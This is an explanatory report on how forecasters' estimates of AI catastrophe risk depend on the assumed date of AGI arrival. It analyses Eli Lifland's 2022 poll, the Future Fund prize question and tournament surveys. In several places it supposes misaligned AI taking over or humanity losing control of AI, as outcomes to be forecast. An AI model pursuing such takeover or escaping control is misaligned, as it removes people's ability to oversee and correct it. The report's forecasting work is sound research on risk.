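# How forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe risk change with the assumed date of arrival

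## Arrival dates, catastrophe estimates and how they combine

Since at least 2014, AI researchers, forecasters and survey organisations have tried to estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. People in the field call this probability "p(doom)" and usually give it as a single figure, such as 10% by the end of the century. A few surveys ask for separate estimates, assuming that AI able to do nearly all human work arrives by 2030, in the 2030s, or later. The answers show whether a person thinks early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival, less dangerous, or about the same.

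A single estimate of catastrophe risk combines a judgement about when advanced AI will arrive with a judgement about how dangerous it will be. Two people can therefore both say 10% but disagree on both judgements. One may be sure that the AI will arrive this century and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it does, while the other puts the chance of arrival this century at 20% and the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 50%. Some people also use these figures loosely. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

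### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all the work people do, but surveys and other studies define it more exactly and in quite different ways. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on short-range forecasting questions), uses one of the strictest definitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), announcing an essay contest on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as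 AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set the bar at AI that does better STEM research than the best human scientists, whatever else it can do. An AI that excelled at chemistry research but could not run a sales team might pass Field's test and fail the other two.

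Small changes of wording can move the expected date by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, so either difference could have contributed. Some respondents may also have taken "automation" to mean that employers had adopted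 the machines. The 69-year gap is longer than the periods most questions about risk cover, and a forecaster told to suppose that "AGI" arrives in the 2030s may be picturing either milestone.

Transformative AI is a related idea, defined by how much the AI changes the world rather than how many human abilities it has. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer one that a technology could meet in any of several ways. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing an invention that then drives such a transition. It might perform, at about human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of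 its wages. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might be the main cause of the change. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI, so a system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough.

The comparison with the industrial revolution has proved hard to interpret. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed the definitions then in use and found it far from obvious what would count as a "comparable" change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers imagine a change that is much too small. He charted six measures of human welfare and power, and on these the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. Some survey designers avoid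 the problem by specifying a rate of economic growth instead.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The outcome must be defined as carefully as the trigger, because the definition makes a large difference to the estimates. The simplest outcome to define is extinction, the death of every human. Forecasting organisations often pair it with a lower threshold. Ezra Karger worked on a large 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he explained that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophic risk", meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The expert panel uses nearly the same threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as a five-year period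 in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start die by the end. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction.

Loss of control is a different kind of outcome, because its definition does not mention deaths. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts it cites think this could end in human extinction, and others find that implausible. The report also distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people lose control by relying on AI for too many important decisions, without any system seizing it. If a survey question says only "loss of control", respondents have to decide whether the passive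 form counts. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, but in the statement Axios quoted, Christiano said only that "most people could die" in that case.

Many surveys and essays use the wider term "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves considers and rejects defining the term as human extinction alone. Whether permanent loss of control counts is debatable. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes a separate premise that the unintended, permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and grants that someone optimistic about what the AI systems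 would do with the future could deny it. Grace and colleagues ask about extinction and similarly severe, permanent disempowerment in one question, so a respondent who fears only disempowerment can give the same answer as one who fears only extinction.

An estimate for one of these outcomes can't be used as an estimate for another. A rapid extinction would pass the 10% threshold, but a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive. Terrorists might kill that many people using AI that fully obeyed them, and AI systems might take permanent control without killing anyone. A person can therefore answer 3% to one question and 30% to another without contradiction.

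### From arrival dates to an overall risk

An arrival distribution is the set of probabilities that one forecaster gives to AGI arriving in each of several periods. The expert panel's answers from April and May 2026 provide a rough one. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecasts give a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. There is then a 20% chance of each of five outcomes: arrival by 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, between 2065 and 2100, or not before 2100. Because this distribution multiplies medians from separate answers, it may not match any one expert's view.

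Such distributions depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half in which years it would reach certain probabilities. For machines able to do every task, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's.

Conditional risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe on the assumption that AGI arrives in a stated period. If a forecaster gives one such probability for each period and sets them out in order of date, the result is a risk-by-date curve. The arrival distribution and the curve together determine the overall risk:

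P(C) = Σ P(Aᵢ) × P(C | Aᵢ)

Here C is the catastrophe, Aᵢ is the arrival of AGI in period i, and P(C | Aᵢ) is the probability of the catastrophe given that arrival. For each period, the forecaster multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by the risk if it does, and adds up the results. The periods must not overlap and must together cover every possibility, so a forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive needs an extra term for that case. This term is zero if only catastrophes from AGI count.

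Take an imaginary forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive eventually and thinks early arrival the most dangerous.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 2040 or later | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 19% |

The overall risk of 19% is an average of the three conditional risks, weighted by the chance of each arrival period. Nobody can recover the curve from this average alone, because a forecaster who put the risk at 19% in every period would have the same average as many forecasters whose curves rise. To tell them apart, a survey has to include a separate question about each period, as a small online poll did in 2022.

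### Three questions that sound alike

The answer to "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2100?" is a fixed-horizon estimate. The question assumes nothing about when AGI arrives, so the estimate has to include the chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. The answer to "How likely is a catastrophe if AGI arrives in the 2030s?" assumes that arrival date and gives one point on the risk-by-date curve. "How much safer would we be if AGI came ten years later than it otherwise would?" is about the effect of a change that somebody might bring about, such as an international agreement to slow development.

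It is easy to confuse the risk of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives with the risk over a fixed period, which also depends on whether AI arrives in that period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists both kinds of estimate in the same table. An 18% average from a 2014 expert survey is the chance of catastrophe once machines can do most human professions, while a 10% estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* is the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI during this century. The paper uses Ord's figure as a reasonable guide to how dangerous superintelligent AI would be, on the stated assumption that such AI will very probably arrive this century. This assumption matters because, if the chance of arrival this century were only 50% and all of the risk came from arrival, a 10% risk over the century would mean a 20% risk given arrival.

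The same paper is mainly about delay, whose effects can't be read off a risk-by-date curve. Its guess is that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would lower that risk by about one percentage point. It weighs this gain against the other dangers that would build up while humanity waited, above all new technologies such as synthetic biology, which a well-aligned superintelligence might have helped to contain. The imaginary forecaster's curve drops by ten points between the first period and the 2030s, but a delay of some years would not necessarily remove ten points of risk, because a world in which AGI comes late without deliberate delay may differ from ours in many other ways.

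### Why the shape of the curve matters

A falling curve means the forecaster gives the highest risk if AGI arrives soon and a lower risk for each later period. A flat curve means the risk is the same whatever the date, and a rising curve means it is higher the later AGI arrives.

How risk varies with the arrival date affects which scenario to prepare for. In the worked example, arrival before 2030 has a 20% probability but accounts for 6 of the 19 percentage points of total risk, nearly a third. People who want to reduce the total would have reason to give early arrival more attention than its probability alone suggests, though they would also have to consider how much their work could change in the little time available. The date also affects which work is useful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that safety research on present-day machine learning is more likely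 to apply to transformative AI if it arrives soon, and that expected dates may also affect where funders put their money.

The curve also determines how a forecaster's overall risk estimate should respond to news about timing. Suppose surprising results persuade the imaginary forecaster to move 20 points of probability from "2040 or later" to "before 2030", and to change nothing else. The chances of arrival become 40%, 50% and 10%, and the overall risk rises from 19% to 23%. With a flat curve, it would not change. If the example's risks were reversed, with 10% for the earliest period and 30% for the latest, the same news would lower the overall risk from 21% to 17%. Expecting AGI sooner is therefore not by itself a reason to raise one's estimate of the eventual risk. But an estimate of the risk by a fixed date can rise even with a flat curve, because earlier arrival makes a catastrophe before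 that date more likely.

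## A 2022 poll that asked for risk in each arrival period

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, asked readers of two online forums how likely an AI catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods (*Forecasting thread*, 2022). Lifland knew of many surveys about the size of the risk or the date of AGI, but none that asked how the risk varies with the date. The answers appeared beside the respondents' names or usernames, so anyone can compare one person's estimates across the five periods.

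The five periods were before 2025, 2025 to 2030, 2030 to 2040, 2040 to 2060, and after 2060. Each question told people to assume that AGI arrived in the period and asked for the probability of an "AI-caused existential catastrophe", on a scale from 1% to 99%. No question set a closing date for the catastrophe, so a lower estimate for late arrival can't be due to there being less time for one to happen. If the questions had closed in 2100, AGI arriving in 2070 would have had only 30 years to cause a catastrophe, and that alone would probably have lowered the estimates for late arrival.

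Forty-seven accounts answered at least one question, and 33 answered all five. The respondents aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, forecasters or the public, because Lifland posted the poll on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where the dangers of advanced AI have long been a main subject, and anyone could answer. At least one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered twice. He explained in a comment that he had not realised both forums were showing the same poll. Two other accounts have nearly identical names and gave similar answers, so they may also belong to one person.

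Respondents could see the figures others gave, and Lifland posted a full set of estimates four minutes after opening the thread. Some people may have moved their answers towards the ones already posted.

The poll did not define AGI. A reader asked which definition Lifland was using, and the thread contains no reply. The definition could easily have affected the answers. Lifland told another reader that the first misaligned AGI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) might not be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially on a weak definition of AGI. The missing definition is a bigger problem for comparing different people's answers than for comparing one person's answers across periods, because each respondent probably had roughly the same system in mind throughout. But someone asked in 2022 to imagine AGI before 2025 might have pictured a sudden leap to something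 far beyond human ability, and then pictured a less capable system arriving after 2060.

The answers also reflect forecasters' views at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after Lifland opened the poll, and the earliest of the five periods has since ended without AGI.

### The answers

The median estimate falls from each period to the next.

| AGI arrives | Number of answers | Median risk | Middle half of answers | Lowest and highest |
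|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 40 | 87% | 74% to 95% | 3% and 99% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 42 | 74.5% | 53% to 90% | 3% and 99% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 43 | 65% | 41% to 75% | 3% and 96% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 41 | 46% | 25% to 56% | 2% and 87% |
| After 2060 | 42 | 34% | 15% to 45% | 2% and 63% |

Risk estimates were above 50% in 32 of the 42 answers for arrival between 2025 and 2030, and in five of 42 for arrival after 2060.

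These medians include suspected duplicate accounts, and slightly different people answered each question, but neither problem explains the fall. Removing one account from each pair changes no median by more than three points. The 33 accounts that answered every question have medians of 87%, 75%, 65%, 47% and 35%, almost the same as those for the full set.

The periods differ greatly in length, so the medians seem to fall more steadily than they do. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, the median drops by more than three percentage points a year from "before 2025" to "2025 to 2030", then by about 1.3 points a year until the period from 2040 to 2060. The steepest part of the curve therefore depends on answers about AGI arriving within 28 months, which Lifland thought only 1% likely. Comparisons that start with "2025 to 2030" are safer.

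The median estimate fell for later arrival periods, and so did most individual estimates. Of the 39 accounts that answered for both 2025 to 2030 and after 2060, 37 gave a lower figure for the later period, two of them by only one percentage point, and the other two gave a higher figure. The median change was a fall of 40 percentage points. Of the 33 accounts that answered for all five periods, 29 never raised their estimate from one period to the next. Three of the other four raised it only between "before 2025" and "2025 to 2030", by at most ten points.

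The layout of the poll may have encouraged this pattern. People saw the five questions together, in date order, and someone who had just entered 60% might have entered 55% next because a steady decline looked sensible. A survey could test for this by giving each question to a separate group, but it would then not show how any one person's estimates changed with the date. It seems less likely that layout alone produced a typical fall of 40 points, or that so many people would have agreed on the direction if they had no view about it.

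### Individual curves

Respondents who thought the risk falls with later arrival differed a good deal on how much it falls. The table gives the answers of four well-known forecasters and three other respondents. The last column compares the odds of catastrophe for arrival between 2025 and 2030 with the odds for arrival after 2060.

| Respondent | Before 2025 | 2025 to 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | After 2060 | Change in odds |
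|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | Fall 9-fold |
| Katja Grace | no answer | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% | Fall 3.3-fold |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | Fall 2.9-fold |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | Fall 1.8-fold |
| Nearly flat | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% | Fall 1.5-fold |
| Falling, then rising | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% | Rise 3.7-fold |
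| Rising | 28% | 36% | no answer | no answer | 63% | Rise 3-fold |

Grace led the large survey of AI researchers in late 2023. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

Kokotajlo's estimate falls steeply for arrival dates up to 2040 and then stays at 50%. He commented that his last two figures were higher than he had expected, partly because he thought some worlds where AGI arrives late would be strange and dangerous. He was fairly confident that the risk was very high if AGI came soon, but had little confidence in his figures for late arrival. Greenblatt's estimate also levels off, falling by only two percentage points between the last two periods. Grace's falls fastest at the end, from 8% to 4%.

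The respondent whose estimates fall and then rise gave the lowest risk for AGI arriving in the 2030s and the highest for it arriving after 2060. The only respondent whose estimates rise throughout skipped the two middle periods. Neither gave reasons in the thread, so it isn't clear whether they had the same worry about late arrival.

### Comparing steepness in odds

From 2025–2030 to after 2060, Grace's estimate falls by two thirds and Lifland's by only a quarter. Lifland's fall is nearly twice as large in percentage points, at 15 to Grace's 8, but percentage points are a poor measure of how steep these curves are because Grace started at 12% and could not have fallen by 15 points.

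Dividing one probability by the other fixes that problem, but which curve looks steeper then depends on whether the survey asks for the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. A measure of steepness should not depend on that choice. Grace's risk of catastrophe falls threefold, from 12% to 4%, and Kokotajlo's falls only 1.8-fold, from 90% to 50%, so Grace's curve now looks steeper. If the same people had given the chance of avoiding catastrophe, Kokotajlo's curve would look steeper, because his chance rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, while Grace's rises only from 88% to 96%.

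Odds avoid both difficulties. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 90% risk is odds of 9 to 1, and a 50% risk is odds of 1 to 1, so Kokotajlo's odds fall 9-fold. Grace's odds fall 3.3-fold (from 0.136 to 0.042), Lifland's 1.8-fold (from 1.5 to 0.82) and Greenblatt's 2.9-fold (from 1.13 to 0.39). The factor is the same whichever outcome the question is about, because it is the product of the two ratios in the previous paragraph. For Kokotajlo, 1.8 times 5 is 9.

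The factor also measures how strongly a forecaster associates early arrival with catastrophe. Among the futures Kokotajlo considers possible, the ratio of arrivals between 2025 and 2030 to arrivals after 2060 is nine times as high in those that end in catastrophe as in those that don't. The factor doesn't depend on how likely he thinks each arrival period is, so it describes his curve separately from his timing forecast.

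By this measure Grace's curve is steeper than Lifland's, although Grace thinks catastrophe is far less likely at every date. Across the 39 accounts that answered for both periods, the median drop in risk is nearly sixfold. Kokotajlo's curve is steeper than the median, and the curves of Lifland, Greenblatt and Grace are shallower.

The measure becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. The respondent whose estimates were nearly flat went from 3% to 2%, which counts as a 1.5-fold fall. But the form took whole percentages, so the true figures might have been 2.6% and 2.4%, which are almost the same. Someone who entered 99% might have meant 97% or 99.9%, which are odds of 32 to 1 and 999 to 1. The largest factors in the poll, some above 100, come from people who started at 98% or 99%, so they are weak evidence of exactly how steep those curves were.

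Odds are useful for comparing the shapes of the curves, but percentage points are the right unit for adding up risk, because a forecaster's overall estimate is an average of probabilities. Kokotajlo's fall of 40 points therefore affects his overall estimate much more than Grace's fall of 8 points affects hers.

Even when risk is measured in odds, the estimates of respondents who were most worried about early arrival fell most steeply as the arrival date moved later. Seven accounts put the risk for 2025 to 2030 at 95% or more, and their odds all fell at least 19-fold by the last period. Five accounts put it at 12% or less, and none of their odds fell more than 3.3-fold. Noisy answers would produce some of this difference, because people selected for extreme early figures are likely to have less extreme later ones. But the gap is wide, which suggests that many of the most pessimistic respondents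 were worried about AGI arriving soon rather than about AGI at any date.

Respondents' estimates differed more from one another than the typical respondent's estimate changed across arrival dates. For arrival in 2025 to 2030, answers ranged from 3% to 99%, a difference of about 3,200-fold in odds. The middle half of those answers ranged from 53% to 90%, an eightfold difference in odds. The typical respondent's odds changed less than eightfold between AGI arriving in the late 2020s and AGI arriving after 2060.

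### Lifland's reasons and overall estimate

Lifland explained the estimates of 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% and 45% by starting from an overall success chance of about 50% and dividing it among three ways humanity might avoid catastrophe.

Lifland gave a 10% chance that alignment is not very hard and that common-sense safety work is enough. In that case, timing would make little difference, though short timelines might make things slightly worse.

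Lifland gave a further 20% chance that people solve alignment mostly through hard technical work, with little help from governments or coordination between developers, but probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems in aligning stronger ones. He thought extra time would matter most in this case, because it would allow more technical work and let the field of AI safety grow. The benefit was uncertain, however, because on some assumptions a later arrival would leave people less time to work with powerful systems before they became dangerous, and those might be the most useful systems to study.

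The last 20% was for success through hard technical work combined with strong coordination. Governments and companies would slow development and spend a long time with systems capable enough to help with alignment but too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland was unsure whether later arrival would help, because coordination would be harder and the leading developers by then might not care about alignment. On balance, Lifland guessed that extra time would help a little, probably because it would bring more "warning shots", accidents serious enough to alert people without being catastrophic.

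These judgements explain why the curve falls slowly. The chance of success rises from 35% for arrival before 2025 to 55% for arrival after 2060. If the easy-alignment case contributes 10 points whatever the date, the other two cases together must contribute 25 points in the first period and 45 in the last. Lifland did not divide those points between the two cases and called the conversion from intuitions to figures very rough, which is consistent with the even five-point steps in the estimates.

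Lifland also gave a probability for each arrival period, and so supplied everything needed to calculate an overall risk.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
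| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Lifland noted that the total agreed with the original guess of about 50%. This agreement shows that the figures are consistent, but it does not independently support the guess, because Lifland derived the curve from the same intuitions.

The arrival chances add up to 100%, with no separate chance that AGI never arrives. If Lifland meant the last period to include that possibility, the calculation applies a 45% risk to it instead of zero. A 5% chance that AGI never arrives, for example, would then make the total a little over two percentage points too high.

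Arrival after 2060 contributes more to the total risk than any other period, even though it has the lowest risk, because Lifland thought it the most likely. Arrival before 2030 contributes 5.45 of the 50.45 percentage points, or about 11% of the total risk, and has 9% of the probability. Because the risk differs only modestly between periods, each period's share of the total risk is close to its share of the probability.

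The poll's median estimates fall from 87% to 34% across the arrival periods, a much steeper curve than Lifland's. Combined with Lifland's arrival chances, they still give an overall risk of about 49%, only a point or so below Lifland's figure. But if a forecaster instead gives a 50% chance to arrival between 2025 and 2030, 30% to the 2030s, 10% to 2040–2060 and 10% to later, Lifland's curve gives an overall risk of 56% and the poll's medians give about 65%. Two people who agreed on the overall risk in 2022 could therefore have moved about nine points apart by changing their timelines in the same way.

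### What the same forecasters have published since

None of the four forecasters appears to have published a new set of risks by arrival date in 2025 or 2026. The question later appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site, as Kokotajlo pointed out in October 2022. Since then, he, Greenblatt and Lifland have said a lot about when they expect AGI, and Kokotajlo and Greenblatt have given risk estimates that depend on how governments and companies respond.

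Lifland's expected dates have moved much earlier since 2022. That year, Lifland gave a 37% chance of AGI before 2040 and a 62% chance before 2060, so the median was around 2050. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode from August 2026, Lifland recalled a median of about 2031 for broadly superhuman AI around the time *AI 2027* came out in 2025. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario, includes Lifland and Kokotajlo. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland's median for an "automated coder" moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task moved about a year and a half earlier.

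The arrival chances from 2022 are therefore no guide to Lifland's overall estimate today. If Lifland still held the old curve, the total would be between 45% and 60%, because AGI did not arrive before 2025 and the risks for the remaining periods all fall in that range. But Lifland's curve may have changed. In the podcast, Lifland argued that early arrival tends to go with a fast "takeoff", the period between AI taking over coding and AI becoming superintelligent. If AI can fully automate coding within a year, that stage needed relatively little extra computing power and research, and later stages probably will too. In 2022 Lifland had worried that late arrival might leave less time with powerful systems. The newer argument instead links late arrival to a slower takeoff, which would be a reason for a steeper curve.

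Kokotajlo now expects AI to take over AI research and development even sooner, with a median of the end of 2028. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he said that loss of control was more likely than not if companies kept racing. That is consistent with the 90% he gave in 2022 for arrival between 2025 and 2030, but also with a much lower figure. He also put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% under "Plan A", the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

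This 15% doesn't show that he has become more optimistic about late arrival since 2022, when he answered 50% for arrival between 2040 and 2060. The 15% is for Plan A, one particular future in which the two countries verify each other's compliance and developers publish their research. The poll's question covered every way in which AGI might come late, including the strange worlds that worried him. The dates don't match either. In the mid-2030s under Plan A, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts and then pause before going further. By many definitions that AI is already AGI, which would put Plan A in the poll's 2030 to 2040 period, for which Kokotajlo answered 75%.

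*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover in five situations that differ in how much effort goes into preventing it. The risk ranges from 7% in the most favourable, again called Plan A, to 75% in Plan E, where there is almost no dedicated effort. That is a 40-fold difference in odds, compared with a sevenfold difference between Greenblatt's 2022 estimates for arrival before 2025 and after 2060. The comparison is loose because the two sets of estimates measure different outcomes and are three years apart, but it suggests that Greenblatt considers the response to AI more important than the arrival date. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt gave a median of about 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. Greenblatt's risk estimate in the 2022 poll for arrival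 in the 2030s was 41%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published in January 2026, comes closer to repeating Lifland's exercise. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It rates the risk of AI takeover as lower on the longer timelines, as most of the poll's respondents did, but gives no percentages for that risk. It does give percentages for a different disaster, in which AI systems do not take over but fewer than 20 people gain control of nearly all the world's resources. One of the note's two authors put this risk at 24% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. The other put it at about 20%, 13.5% and 20%.

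Both sets of estimates are lowest for the middle date. The authors thought that later arrival would give the world more time to prepare and make coups in the United States less likely, but would also make China more likely to lead the field, and they expected power to become more concentrated there. They described their figures as guesses, so differences of four to seven points are weak evidence of a real dip. Still, Lifland's poll did not specify whether such a seizure of power would count as an "AI-caused existential catastrophe", and respondents who included it might reasonably have given estimates that varied less with arrival date than those of respondents thinking only of AI takeover.

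## Questions that assume AGI by a single cutoff date

Lifland's poll divided the future into five arrival periods, but few surveys do this. In the most common design, respondents estimate how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives at any time before a single date, usually 2070. One probability therefore has to cover arrival in 2028, 2045 and 2069.

### The Future Fund's prize question

The question that assumes AGI by 2070 spread from a prize competition. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its main assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there at the time, published the competition's questions. One was how likely humanity would be, if AGI arrived by 2070, to go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential through losing control of AGI.

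Beckstead's answer was 15%. An analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. He said his probabilities were odds at which he would be roughly equally willing to bet for or against, and that they did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team. After FTX filed for bankruptcy and the team resigned, he added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

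Beckstead defined AGI as AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour, meaning that for any job a person can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree would also count, as would any AI that caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's future, even if the economy never grew quickly. This last provision slightly raises the conditional risk, because any AI that destroys humanity counts as AGI, however narrow its abilities.

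Beckstead probably took the 2070 date from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, whose analysis he found broadly convincing. Carlsmith used 2070 as the deadline for both the technology and the catastrophe. He put the overall risk at 5%, starting from a 65% chance that the relevant systems would be possible and affordable by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if that condition is met. Beckstead's estimate is nearly twice as high, at 15%. He applied the deadline only to AGI, so he would count a disaster in 2150 caused by AGI from 2069, and he thought Carlsmith's total might be somewhat low. Either difference could help explain the gap.

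The 15% has no closing date, which makes it hard to compare with other forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of the 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the Future Fund's estimate of extinction risk by 2070 as 5.8%. This is 15% multiplied by a 39% chance of AGI by 2070, which is interpolated linearly between Beckstead's 20% for AGI by 2043 and his 60% for AGI by 2100. But the product is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows at any later time, so Beckstead's risk of catastrophe by 2070 should be lower. His 15% also covers outcomes other than extinction.

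In 2023 Schukraft and Favaloro used nearly the same question for Open Philanthropy's $225,000 essay contest. They too asked only about catastrophes due to loss of control, which excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI they control. One entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, answered about 6%, but estimated the risk from all AGI-related catastrophes, including those the question excluded, at about 12%.

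### The survey after the 2022 tournament

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (June to October 2022) estimated the risk by set years, without assuming when AGI would arrive. In the organisers' follow-up survey, between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI specialists answered the questions about extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports their median answers alongside their tournament forecasts, although two of the specialists had made no such forecast.

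| Assumption | Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The survey defined AGI much as Beckstead did, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Participants had worked in teams during the tournament and could win rewards for accuracy and good explanations, but they answered the follow-up alone and without those incentives. Some may have answered before ChatGPT came out on 30 November and others after.

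Between the first two rows, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples and the specialists' triples. The assumption of AGI by 2070 may not account for all of the increase, because the questions also differ in the outcome they describe. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The follow-up asked only for the probability of human extinction, without saying that AI had to be the cause. Someone who answered it literally would have included extinction from any cause, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases.

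The tournament also included a question about extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster gave that a 1% chance by 2100, the same figure as in the follow-up, which assumed AGI by 2070. Taken literally, these answers imply that assuming AGI made no difference to superforecasters' estimates of total risk, which is hard to believe because AI already accounted for a large part of that total. Many people probably took the follow-up question to be about AI because it began with the assumption of AGI. The match is also rough, because the two medians come from slightly different groups and people often round small risks to 1%. Even so, the survey can't show how much of the fourfold rise came from assuming AGI and how much from no longer requiring AI to be the cause.

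Extending the deadline by a century tripled the superforecasters' median, from 1% to 3%, but raised the specialists' only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters therefore placed most of the extinction risk following AGI after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI's arrival. The specialists seem to have thought that extinction, if it happened, would probably happen before 2100. A 2100 deadline also includes less of the eventual risk if AGI arrives late, because less time remains for extinction to follow.

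The questions about transformative AI used a definition based entirely on growth. It required world economic output, after inflation, to be more than 15% above that of any earlier year, which rules out a mere recovery from a slump. The superforecasters gave the same medians as for AGI, although they thought such growth much less likely. In the same survey, as Hadshar reports in a companion post on timelines, they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and transformative AI by 2070 only 3.8%. The specialists gave 20% and 15%. (The superforecasters' answers at least fit together, since 13% of 1% is less than the 0.225% they gave with no assumption.)

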